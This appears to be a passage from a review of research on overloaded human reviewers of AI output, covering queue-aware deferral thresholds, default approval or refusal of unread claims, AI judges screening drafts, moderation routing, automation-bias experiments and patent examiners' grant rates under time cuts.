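A fraudster who learns the rule's threshold can avoid review by designing claims that look slightly safer than it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random, so that no claim is certain to avoid inspection, however safe it looks.

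### Which cases reach a person

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, θ reflects a desk's average load. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) also bases its congestion cost on long-run traffic. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) instead let the threshold change with the number of cases currently at the desk.

In their model, software gives each new case a risk score s between 0 and 1, and a control rule then leaves the case to the software or sends it to a person. A person should get it if

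c(s) ≥ h + v(n).

Here c(s) is the expected loss from leaving the case to the software, h is the direct cost of a human review, and v(n) is the future cost of adding one more case when n are already at the desk. Wang and Rachev prove that v(n) never falls as n rises, so the threshold for human review rises with the backlog.

Their simulation uses c(s) = 50s² and h = 2. If the desk is so quiet that v is close to zero, every case with a score above 0.2 should go to a person. If a backlog raises v to 6, only cases with a score above 0.4 should.

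The software can also become less reliable, for instance because the kinds of cases coming in have changed. A given score then means a larger expected loss, which is a reason to send more cases to people. But if the problem is likely to last, many more cases will need people in the coming hours, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and is a reason to send fewer. In the simulation, unreliable software doubles the loss to 100s². The threshold then falls from 0.40 to 0.28 if v stays at 6, stays at 0.40 if v rises to 14, and goes up if v rises further.

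Wang and Rachev's theorem that the threshold falls relies on an assumption that rules out this problem. They require the loss from automation to increase by at least as much as v does, for every score and every backlog. This is a demanding condition. In their own simulation, automating a case with a score of zero causes no loss in either state, so the condition holds only if unreliable software never raises v. The threshold still fell in the simulation, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The result seems most likely to hold where errors do far more harm than delay.

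Their capacity limit needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the software receives 300 cases an hour and the ten reviewers can check 60. To keep automated errors within a safety limit, the reviewers must check 45 cases an hour when the software works well and 120 when it doesn't. If the software is unreliable a tenth of the time, they must check an average of 52.5 an hour, which is within their capacity. If it is unreliable a quarter of the time, the average is about 64, which is more than they can check. If it is unreliable more than a fifth of the time, no rule for choosing cases can both meet the safety limit and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. The operator then needs more reviewers, fewer cases or better software.

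Wang and Rachev test their policy only in simulation, on a content moderation desk with five reviewers and ten posts a minute. The average cost was 58 with a fixed threshold, 27 with one that adjusted to the backlog, and 26 with one that also adjusted to reliability. Accounting for reliability saved little money but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

The comparison with the fixed threshold is less convincing. That policy left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 posts at the desk. Under the simulation's cost figures, a fixed threshold of about 0.31 would send 40% of posts to people and should cost about 24 a minute, roughly the same as the two adaptive policies. Wang and Rachev also give the capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 each make 6. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that reacting to the backlog cuts costs by more than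 half.

The model also assumes that reviewers are always right and never speed up, and that the operator knows immediately when the software has become unreliable. Wang and Rachev name reviewer fatigue as a subject for later work. If reviewers make more mistakes when the queue is long, sending them another case achieves less, which would probably raise the threshold further.

### Approving or refusing without reading

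Letting some cases go unread can be part of the best policy. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2022), in *Search Under Accumulated Pressure*, consider a decision-maker who works on one task while others pile up. Early in a task, she should reduce the pile by deciding some of the waiting tasks on her prior belief alone. Later, she should stop the current task early and decide it on what she has learned so far. The largest pile she should tolerate shrinks during the early and late stages of a task but grows during the middle.

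A prior belief alone doesn't settle whether to approve or refuse, because the two mistakes can have different costs. The calculation that follows is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Let q be the share of unread cases that deserve refusal, a the cost of a wrongful approval and b the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving everything costs an average of qa per case, and refusing everything costs (1 − q)b. Approval is the cheaper default if

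qa < (1 − q)b,

or equivalently if q is less than b/(a + b).

Suppose an insurer has 4,000 unread claims, of which 10% are invalid. Paying an invalid claim costs £1,000, and refusing a valid one does £300 of harm. If the insurer approves them all, 400 mistakes cost £400,000. If it refuses them all, 3,600 mistakes cost £1,080,000. Approving them all is better unless more than about 23% of claims are invalid.

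With these numbers, the insurer will instead prefer automatic denial if it bears less than 37% of the harm to its customers. If it bears only a tenth, through complaints and lost business, refusing every claim costs it £108,000. An insurer that keeps the money it would have paid on valid claims might even gain from refusing them, and would then prefer denial however few claims were invalid.

A platform can have the opposite incentive. Suppose that a harmful post does £5,000 of damage, that wrongly removing a harmless one costs £300, and that again 10% of the unread posts are harmful. Removing all the unread posts would do an average of £270 of damage per post, while leaving them all up would do £500. But if nine-tenths of the damage from harmful posts falls on other people, leaving them all up costs the platform only £50 a post.

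The same incentives affect hiring. In the insurance example, perfectly accurate reviews would save £100 a claim compared with approving everything. But if the insurer can refuse everything at a cost to itself of £27 a claim, it won't pay more than £27 for a review. Wang and colleagues similarly find that the consequences of errors for a service's manager and for its patients can affect the best staffing level in different ways.

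An operator with usable risk scores can apply the same rule to each case's score instead of setting one default for all cases. If the insurer counted all the harm, it would approve unread claims with a risk below 23% and refuse those above it. Claims near 23% are most worth a reviewer's time because either default does the most damage there. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer has only one threshold because she can't reject a draft without checking it.

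Refused claimants can also appeal, which creates more work for reviewers. If the insurer denies all 4,000 claims without reading them, it saves the 667 hours that reading them at ten minutes each would have taken. If each appeal takes half an hour and 1% of claimants appeal, the 40 appeals take 20 hours. If half appeal, the 2,000 appeals take 1,000 hours, so the insurer would have saved time by reading every claim. The insurer breaks even if one in three claimants appeals.

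Refusing the appeals unread as well may not stop claimants from trying again. If half of them do so each time, another 1,000 cases return, then 500, and the total approaches 4,000. Automatic approval also creates rework when invalid claims are discovered later, but in this example at most 400 cases can return that way.

Appeals can therefore return to the insurer some of the cost it had shifted to its customers. Suppose that each appeal costs the insurer £200 to handle. If 1% of claimants appeal, automatic denial costs the insurer £116,000 in total, far less than the £400,000 for automatic approval. If 50% appeal, denial costs £508,000. Approval becomes the cheaper default once about 37% of claimants appeal. AI tools that make appeals easy to write push the rate towards that point, but they also give the insurer a reason to make appealing harder.

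## Models of AI help and AI screening in front of reviewers

An organisation with too much to review can use AI to shorten each review, or to screen out bad items before a person sees them. Either can shorten the queue, but can also lengthen it because the AI's mistakes create extra work.

### Shorter tasks, longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways of handling the same stream of tasks. In the manual route, a person takes an hour per task on average, with little variation. In the AI route, software writes a draft, which takes almost no human time, and a person checks it for half an hour. In 15% of cases she misses an error, and repairing the damage takes another two hours and twenty minutes on average. The average human time per task is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33, or 0.85 hours.

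That is a saving of 15%, but the wait also depends on how much handling times vary. For a team that supplies one hour of work per hour, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula becomes

Wq = λq / 2(1 − λτ),

where τ is the average human time per task and q is the average of its square. Squaring gives a few very long tasks a lot of weight. Here q is 1.10 in the manual route and 1.63 in the AI route, which is 48% more. The term 1 − λτ is the team's spare capacity. AI help therefore shortens the wait only if it increases spare capacity by more than 48%.

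| Tasks per hour | Spare capacity, manual | Spare capacity, AI route | Wait, manual | Wait, AI route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

With AI help, a team that is busy half the time gains only 15% in spare capacity, so its tasks wait longer. For a team that is busy 90% of the time, spare capacity more than doubles and the wait falls by over a third. The wait is the same with and without AI help at about 0.76 tasks an hour, so with these numbers AI help lengthens the wait only for teams that receive fewer tasks than that.

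The harm at those desks is also small. The waits in the table only run until somebody starts the task, and the task itself then takes less time with AI. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average time from arrival to completion is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 hours with AI. The AI route doesn't add much more than a minute to that total at any arrival rate.

Bartolucci and Vivo describe rework as returning later, but their formula adds it to the original task, as if the reviewer did both in one sitting, which makes long tasks longer than they need to be. If repairs came back as separate jobs at unrelated times, the same formula would give a wait of about 0.55 hours per job at 0.5 tasks an hour. That is the same as for work done by hand, though the 15% of tasks that came back would wait twice. A lower average task time can still come with a longer queue, but the size of the effect depends heavily on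 how rework reaches the team.

In this model, the wait is shortest when AI is used for all of the tasks or none of them. As long as the team can keep up, the wait either rises with every task moved to AI or falls with every one. This follows from the assumption that all tasks suit AI equally well. Bartolucci and Vivo expect a mixture to be better when some tasks are routine and others aren't, which is probably the case at most real desks.

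### How much AI help stops a backlog from growing

If the manual team is overloaded, AI help has to bring utilization below 1, so the average human time per task matters more than the variation. AI help moves the team towards that only if

checking time + chance of an escaped error × average repair time < manual time.

Drafting speed is not part of this condition. In the example, the left side is 0.85 hours and the right side is 1 hour. Errors get past the reviewer in 15% of cases, but if that rate rose above 21%, the AI route would take more human time than working by hand, and adopting it would make the overload worse.

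Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, a tenth more than the team can do by hand, and each task moved to the AI route saves 0.15 hours. To keep up, the team has to save more than 0.1 hours of work every hour, so it must move more than 0.1/(1.1 × 0.15), or 61%, of its tasks. The average wait is 26 hours if 80% of tasks take the AI route and about 14 hours if all of them do. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, the team can't keep up even if every task takes the AI route.

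A manager who timed only the checking would record half an hour per task and expect capacity to double, when it rises by only 18%. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI appears to require less work than it does whenever customers, auditors or another team deal with the errors. In those cases, the organisation has moved work elsewhere without reducing it.

The same tools may also bring in more work. When tasks arrive at 0.9 an hour, the AI route cuts the wait from 4.95 hours to 3.11, but a 10% rise in arrivals pushes it back up to 5.1 hours. A small increase in submissions can therefore cancel the gain from AI that saves 15% of human time per task. Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed and leave this feedback for later work.

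### An AI judge before the reviewers

AI can also check other AI systems' work. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models an organisation in which AI workers produce drafts and human reviewers must approve each one before release. An AI judge, which is a language model, can accept or reject drafts before they reach the reviewers. The operator decides what share of drafts the judge screens, and the rest go straight to the reviewers. The AI workers redo any draft that the judge or a reviewer rejects. The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible.

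In the main example, taking an hour as the unit of time, the AI workers can produce 100 drafts an hour, 30% of them wrong. The judge can screen 90 an hour. It rejects 10% of correct drafts and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Each reviewer can check ten an hour and never makes a mistake. New tasks arrive at 75 an hour, slightly more than the system could complete even with unlimited reviewers.

Out of 100 drafts, the judge passes 69, of which 63 are correct. A reviewer who sees only the drafts that pass therefore approves 9.1 an hour, compared with 7 if she sees everything. But 7 of the 31 rejected drafts were also correct, and the AI workers have to redo them.

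Whether that is worthwhile depends on the number of reviewers. These figures follow from Lin and Zhang's formulas:

| Human reviewers | Best share of drafts to screen | Tasks completed per hour at that share | With as much screening as possible | With no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 45.7 | 45.7 | 35 |
| 7 | 92% | 62.2 | 62.2 | 49 |
| 8 | 65% | 65.5 | 63.7 | 56 |
| 10 | 0% | 70 | 63.7 | 70 |

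With up to about six reviewers, the judge should screen every draft, because the reviewers are the bottleneck and the AI workers have time to redo rejected drafts. With six to seven reviewers, the judge is at full capacity, so additional drafts go directly to the reviewers.

With seven to ten reviewers, the operator should cut back screening even though the judge has capacity to spare. The AI workers are now fully occupied, so each correct draft the judge rejects means one fewer completed task. Eight reviewers can read 80 of the 100 drafts, so the judge needs to remove only 20. Screening 65 drafts achieves this and loses 4.5 correct ones. Screening 90 would remove 28, leaving the reviewers short of work and losing 6.3 correct drafts. Ten reviewers can read every draft, so screening would only reduce the number of completed tasks.

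Lin and Zhang require only that screened drafts be correct more often than unscreened ones, which is equivalent to the judge being more likely to accept a correct draft than a wrong one. If that holds and reviewers are scarce enough, full screening is best. Letting drafts skip a judge that has time for them can be best only when the AI workers run out of capacity. With plenty of AI workers, the judge should screen every draft, or as many as it can. Since most organisations can probably buy computing more easily than they can hire expert reviewers, the cases with scarce reviewers seem the most relevant.

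When there are several kinds of task, the bottleneck also determines which kind the judge should screen. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge, which rejects 15% of correct drafts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, with a lenient judge, which rejects 5% of correct drafts and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Of the drafts that pass, 95% are correct with the strict judge and 85% with the lenient one. But 28% of the strict judge's rejections are mistakes, compared with 16% of the lenient judge's. If reviewers are scarce, the system should screen the tasks that have the strict judge, so that reviewers see the drafts most likely to be correct. If AI workers are scarce, it should screen the tasks that have the lenient judge, because this causes less needless rework. In between, the best policy is to screen some of both.

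Lin and Zhang tested their policy only in simulations. The policy sends the calculated share of drafts to the judge and limits how many tasks the AI workers take on at once. In 20 randomly generated systems, each run five times, the number of tasks completed was on average within 0.7% of the theoretical maximum in the smallest systems and within 0.1% in systems at least ten times larger.

Lin and Zhang then compared their policy with three simpler ones in the two-judge example, varying the number of reviewers from 3 to 22. When every draft was screened, adding reviewers beyond about 13 didn't help, because drafts built up waiting for the judge. Screening no drafts did badly with fewer than ten reviewers but caught up when there were many. The third policy screened the right share of drafts but let AI workers start a task whenever they were free. It completed as many tasks as Lin and Zhang's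 policy, but its queues kept growing.

That third result matters most for an organisation whose own AI fills the queue. Even a well-chosen level of screening didn't keep the queue short unless the operator also slowed the AI workers down. The comparison favours the new policy, though, because none of the three other policies limited the AI workers. A policy with no judge and a simple limit might also have kept its queues short.

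The judge doesn't remove the need for a default outcome either. A person must approve every draft in this model, so the system never approves anything automatically. But 75 tasks arrive each hour, and with five reviewers at most 46 are completed. The other 29 drop out of the queue while waiting for an AI worker, compared with 40 without the judge. If the tasks were applications, those 29 would in effect be refused.

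### Choosing which posts moderators see

On social media platforms, human reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of posts. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. In 2021, the company's researchers described QUEST, a simulator for its review queues. Later models focus on which posts should enter the queue and in what order.

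*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice as a rule with two thresholds. Software estimates how harmful a post is, then removes it if the estimate is above the upper threshold, keeps it up if below the lower one, and sends it to a person if in between. Both thresholds are fixed, so the queue overflows in busy hours and reviewers have too little to do in quiet ones.

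Their alternative combines three decisions. For every new post, the software provisionally decides whether to keep or remove it, then calculates the expected loss from relying on that decision for as long as people will be viewing the post. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that loss, after weighting, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the software assigns her a post from the queue that is longest after adjusting for how quickly people can review each type.

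Their simulation shows how this works with two types of post. About 16% of posts of the first type are harmful, and the software leaves posts of this type up unless a reviewer intervenes. The second type is borderline: 54% are harmful, and the software removes them. Relying on the software loses about four times as much on a borderline post, so the rule allows a borderline queue about four times as long. On average, 0.6 posts arrive per period and reviewers can check 0.38, but their capacity falls to 0.1 for a fifth of the time.

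Both defaults therefore apply here when the queue is overloaded. Of the posts that nobody reviews, the mostly harmless ones stay up and the borderline ones come down, although 46% of the borderline ones are harmless. As with the insurer's unread claims, the length of the queue doesn't determine which default applies.

Over 500,000 periods, the new rule's losses stayed close to a benchmark that assumes perfectly smooth arrivals and reviews. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in average arrivals and staffing but not to the number of posts waiting. The gap was larger when people viewed each post for longer. This is decent evidence for taking the current backlog into account, but the posts were synthetic, and the software started with the exact frequency of harmful posts in each type.

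In practice, software has to learn how often each type of post is harmful from reviewers' decisions, and a long queue can prevent it from learning. Lykouris and Weng simulated this with one type of post that was harmful half the time and another that was harmful 95% of the time but attracted views for a tenth as long. A standard learning rule never sent a post of the second type to a reviewer, because the first type's queue was always longer. The software kept its initial neutral estimate for the second type and left all of those posts up. Mistaken automatic approvals can therefore continue, because the software would need reviews of those posts to correct its estimate.

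The proposed solution is to reserve a little reviewing time for learning. When the software is unsure whether a type of post is harmful on balance, one post of that type goes to the front of the queue, and at most one such post waits at a time. In the simulation, this identified the harmful type early. The same problem would arise at a claims desk that trained its software only on the claims people had read.

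Software can also put posts in the wrong queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies a reviewer who handles posts that software has sorted into categories, such as hate speech. A simple scheduling rule treats those labels as correct and picks the post for which further delay does the most harm. Lee and colleagues instead use the software's known error rates to estimate what each category really contains.

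Suppose that each further minute of delay does harm in proportion to a post's age, and ten times as much for hate speech as for other posts of the same age. If the labels were perfect, a reviewer should take a post from the ordinary queue only when it has waited ten times as long as the oldest post in the hate-speech queue. But suppose that only 60% of the posts in the hate-speech queue are hate speech, and that 20% of those in the ordinary queue are too. For posts of the same age, the average harm is then 6.4 units in the hate-speech queue and 2.8 in the ordinary queue, so she should switch when the ordinary post has waited 2.3 times as long. If she treats the labels as perfect, hate speech in the ordinary queue stays up far too long.

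Lee and colleagues prove that their correction is close to the best possible when the reviewer is almost fully occupied. They tested it on a simulated moderation desk, using real online comments sorted by fine-tuned language models. With ten categories, the correction beat the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning system, a much more complicated method that learns a scheduling policy by trial and error. They also propose choosing between classifiers by the total harm from the delays each would cause, since equally accurate classifiers can perform very differently once their predictions guide decisions.

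In Lee and colleagues' design, a filter in front of the reviewers removes the posts it rates safest from the queue, and the platform approves those automatically. The mathematics assumes that arrivals stay steady for a few hours and that reviewers can just about keep up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that breaking news or a coordinated flood of toxic posts would violate these assumptions, and those are the occasions when a platform most needs a good rule.

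### Assumed numbers and perfect reviewers

None of these models uses measurements of how AI changed waits at a working review desk. Their numbers are plausible, but some conclusions are sensitive to them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the squared variation of handling times, c², is 1.25 in the AI route. If it were 0.5, AI help would shorten the wait at every arrival rate. They call c² the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on rare failures that may surface long after the task seemed finished.

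The treatment of human reviewers is a larger weakness. Lin and Zhang assume that reviewers catch every wrong draft, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers label every post correctly. Both papers leave reviewer mistakes to later work.

Dropping the assumption can reverse the advice. Suppose Lin and Zhang's example has ten reviewers, who miss one wrong draft in five. If they see all 100 drafts an hour, 6 wrong ones are released. If the judge screens 90 of them, only 8.4 wrong drafts reach the reviewers and 1.7 are released. Screening still loses 6.3 correct drafts an hour, but prevents 4.3 wrong releases. If a wrong release does more than about one and a half times as much harm as losing a correct draft, the operator should keep the judge, even though bypassing it is better in the original model.

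Assuming a constant miss rate may still be too optimistic. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's effort rule, a busy reviewer whose threshold is a 20% risk would spend some time on an unscreened draft, which has a 30% chance of being wrong. A draft that has passed the judge has only a 9% chance, so she would sign it without checking. The judge would then be deciding every screened draft, and her approval would be a nominal review. About one signed draft in eleven would be wrong, compared with none in Lin and Zhang's model. Experiments are needed to show how far real reviewers behave this way.

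## Laboratory experiments on decisions under a waiting line

The models of an overloaded reviewer assume that she weighs delay against error correctly. In a laboratory, researchers can control how much work is waiting and know the right answer to every case, so they can measure how far people's choices fall short of the best ones.

### Testing while cases pile up

Kremer and de Véricourt (2023) ran such a test in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. Participants made diagnoses and could gather more information before each one, while other cases piled up. Kremer and de Véricourt compared the participants' choices with the best policy for the task, using a partially observable Markov decision process, which models a series of choices made while an important fact, here the correct diagnosis, is hidden.

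Like the theoretical stopping rule, the best policy calls for less testing as the line grows, and eventually for none. It can also require a diagnosis before a pending test result arrives. At a claims desk, the reviewer would decide a claim without the medical record requested an hour ago, because 20 more claims have come in since.

Participants stopped testing too early when few cases were waiting, although more testing would have caused little delay for other cases. When many were waiting, they were too slow to make a diagnosis without testing, or without the result they were waiting for. Kremer and de Véricourt use terms such as "undertesting" and "task completion bias", the latter presumably referring to people's reluctance to cut short a case they have started. Overall, participants reacted too little to the length of the line. They made more diagnostic errors and ran up higher congestion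 costs than the best policy would have.

This result only partly supports the prediction that overloaded reviewers check less. Participants checked too much when the line was long, at least by the experiment's standard, which depends on the costs that the experimenters counted. A reviewer who insists on reading a file before refusing a benefit might look just as biased, even though the claimant would probably welcome it.

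### How the biases lengthen the queue

A made-up example shows how reacting too little to the load can cause both errors and delay. A reviewer can run 12 checks an hour, each correct 80% of the time, and half of all claims are invalid. Four claims an hour arrive during a four-hour morning and 12 an hour during a four-hour afternoon. If she adapts to the load, she runs three checks per claim in the morning and follows the majority, then runs one per claim in the afternoon. If she doesn't adapt, she always runs two checks per claim and guesses when they disagree.

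| | Adapts to the load | Always runs two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, morning | 90% | 80% |
| Share of the morning spent checking | 100% | 67% |
| Correct decisions, afternoon | 80% | 80% |
| Claims undecided at the end of the day | 0 | 24 |

The reviewer who doesn't adapt is idle for a third of the morning, when she could have done a third check on each claim without delaying anyone. In the afternoon, doing a second check halves the number of claims she can decide and doesn't make her more accurate, because it either confirms the first check or forces her to guess. By the end of the day, 24 claims are undecided. She has time for only eight of them the next morning, and another 24 go undecided that afternoon, so the backlog grows by 16 claims a day from then on.

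If reviewers are slow to shorten their checks, the operator has to relieve the queue another way, possibly by setting a default outcome for claims that reviewers are unwilling to decide without reading. Kremer and de Véricourt point out that the participants' biases increased both errors and congestion, so correcting them could reduce both. The easiest correction is probably to have reviewers check more in quiet hours.

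### AI advice against the clock

Kremer and de Véricourt's participants worked from test results, whereas a reviewer of AI output usually sees a recommendation, which she can simply accept when she is short of time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimates to help them. In each session, half of the images had a time limit.

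AI help made the estimates more accurate overall, and it reduced the harm that time limits did when the experts worked alone. But it also sometimes led experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one because of wrong AI advice, which Rosbach and colleagues call automation bias. The rate was about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies from other medical fields.

The time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice,

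w = (F − I)/(A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Suppose that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an expert working alone says 30%, and the AI says 60%. If w is 0.4, she ends up at 42%, and if it is 0.6, she ends up at 48%. Either answer counts as one case of automation bias if both are too far off to be correct, but the second error is half as large again.

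In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. The time limit increased the AI's influence, although the experts' own estimates still counted for slightly more. Relying on advice this much isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to go halfway towards good independent advice, and that people typically go only about 30% of the way. However, the experts also moved towards the AI's figure when it was wrong.

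Switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but this is weak evidence that pressure doesn't increase them. The experts made 560 estimates with AI help, so a 7% rate means about 40 switches at most, divided between timed and untimed images. With so few, an increase of a third could easily have gone unnoticed.

Earlier experiments found opposite effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people under time pressure relied more on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. One possible reason for relying on it less is that advice takes time to read and compare with one's own view.

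Time pressure can also cause errors without any AI. *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), a summary on the patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes an experiment by ALQahtani and colleagues in which junior hospital doctors diagnosed written cases less accurately when they were short of time. Poor decisions by busy reviewers using AI tools therefore don't prove that the reviewers trust the AI too much.

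### Showing the advice later

One possible remedy is to make reviewers form their own view first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, describes designs that delay the AI's recommendation or require a provisional decision before showing it. It also notes that adding explanations to recommendations reduced overreliance on wrong advice in some studies and increased it in others.

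Making a provisional decision takes time, however. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) hypothesized that time pressure would increase overreliance when people see the advice first, but not necessarily when they see it after deciding, because deciding first slows them down. That delay could overload a busy desk. If forming a view first adds two minutes to a ten-minute review, ten reviewers can decide 50 cases an hour instead of 60. A desk that receives 54 an hour would then go from 90% utilization to 108%.

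An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. In pilot studies for the same project, many people reported either ignoring the AI or relying on it heavily. A desk split evenly between these two groups might have the same average reliance as one where everyone gives the advice moderate weight. But at the first desk, catching a wrong recommendation would depend mostly on who picked up the case.

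Greater reliance on AI doesn't by itself favour approval or refusal. Suppose that, in every hundred claims, the software wrongly recommends refusing eight and approving two, and that reviewers accept half of its mistakes. They then sign four wrongful refusals and one wrongful approval. If pressure raises the acceptance rate to 75%, they sign six wrongful refusals and 1.5 wrongful approvals. Both kinds of error increase, but the ratio stays at four to one, the same as in the software's mistakes. It would change only if reviewers accepted one kind of mistake more often than the other.

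### Students, professionals and stakes

Many experiments use participants who don't do the job being studied. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* asked 150 laypeople in Spain to judge the guilt of several defendants with help from a faulty AI system. The paper acknowledges that prison and court officials would have been more suitable participants.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8% across all participants but by 9.6% among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index on which a value above 1 means the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least eleven years' experience.

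That protection is far from complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

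These much larger falls can't be compared directly with the pathologists' 7%. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, whereas the 7% depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. They also made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system before 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A product that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust within weeks, but one that was wrong once in 200 cases could keep it for years. A short session can't show how reviewers would treat such a rare mistake.

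Results vary widely even among health professionals, so an acceptance rate from one profession is a poor estimate for another. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite trusting these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may explain part of the difference.

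In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes tended to defer to wrong AI advice more, though this was only a trend. This casts some doubt on another common objection to these experiments, that people might check more carefully if a mistake could hurt someone. Participants who took longer over a decision were better at sticking to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice. They chose how long to take, so giving people more time might not have the same effects.

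### Why assign the load at random

In field studies, busy periods can differ from quiet ones in more than workload. Suppose a claims office approves 70 of 100 claims on a quiet day. On a busy day it receives 100 similar claims plus 50 simple, valid ones from people who used AI to file. If reviewers apply the same standards as before, they approve 120 of the 150, and the approval rate rises from 70% to 80%. An outsider could easily conclude that the heavier workload had made reviewers more lenient.

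Hospital researchers face the same difficulty. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) used more than 350,000 emergency department visits to study how crowding affects the accuracy of decisions to admit patients or send them home. Handel (2026) reports that emergency doctors under heavy load order more tests overall but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones. The same doctor admits 28% more patients of the same kind in the busiest tenth of conditions than in the quietest. That comparison removes differences between doctors and many differences between patients, but patients who come in on a crowded night may still be sicker in ways the records don't show.

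Random assignment avoids this problem. If everyone gets the same cases and chance decides who has five waiting and who has 50, any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the load. The experimenter can also plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them people accept, which is hard to do in an office where nobody knows the right answer to most cases.

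Experiments can also separate features of a queue that occur together in real offices. In *What's in a Queue?* (2026), each worker has a separate queue, and new jobs arrive during the session. Some workers choose the order freely, some commit to an order beforehand, and others have to take either the easiest or the oldest job first. Another part of the experiment hides the queue to separate the effect of seeing work pile up from the effect of having to do it. Each group has about 100 workers. Workers must finish every job, so none can leave the queue by default.

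None of these experiments combines AI recommendations with a growing line of cases. Rosbach and colleagues' experts had a time limit for some images, but taking longer over one image didn't delay anyone else's diagnosis. To test the combination, researchers could give claims handlers the same files, include some wrong recommendations to approve and some to refuse, and randomly vary the number of files waiting. The results would show whether a longer line makes people accept more wrong recommendations, and whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals increase more.

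## Natural experiments in patent offices, courts and banks

Researchers can't assign caseloads to patent examiners and judges at random, but occasionally an office rule or an outside event comes close by cutting the time professionals have without changing the cases they decide. Studies of these changes show which way experienced reviewers' decisions shift when they have less time. Their data come from before generative AI, so they can't show what AI does to a queue.

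### Examiners who lose hours when promoted

US law presumes that an invention qualifies for a patent, so an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office has to grant an application unless she sets out a reason to reject it. Rejecting an application usually means searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and then writing an argument. An examiner who runs out of time before she finds a reason therefore approves the application.

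The patent office sets how many hours an examiner gets per application based on the technology and her pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15%, presumably because senior examiners should need less time. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses this rule to examine how the same person decides with less time, with data on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so a promotion shouldn't change the quality of the applications an examiner receives.

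Following individual examiners over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as a tendency for lenient examiners to stay longer. But examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, so Frakes and Wasserman made a second estimate that adjusts for years of service. They could do this because examiners spend different lengths of time in each grade.

| Pay grade | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, adjusted for years of service |
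|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Between the lowest and highest of these grades, the time per application falls by about half and the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as those at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate of 68% would fall by about 14 points, which would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

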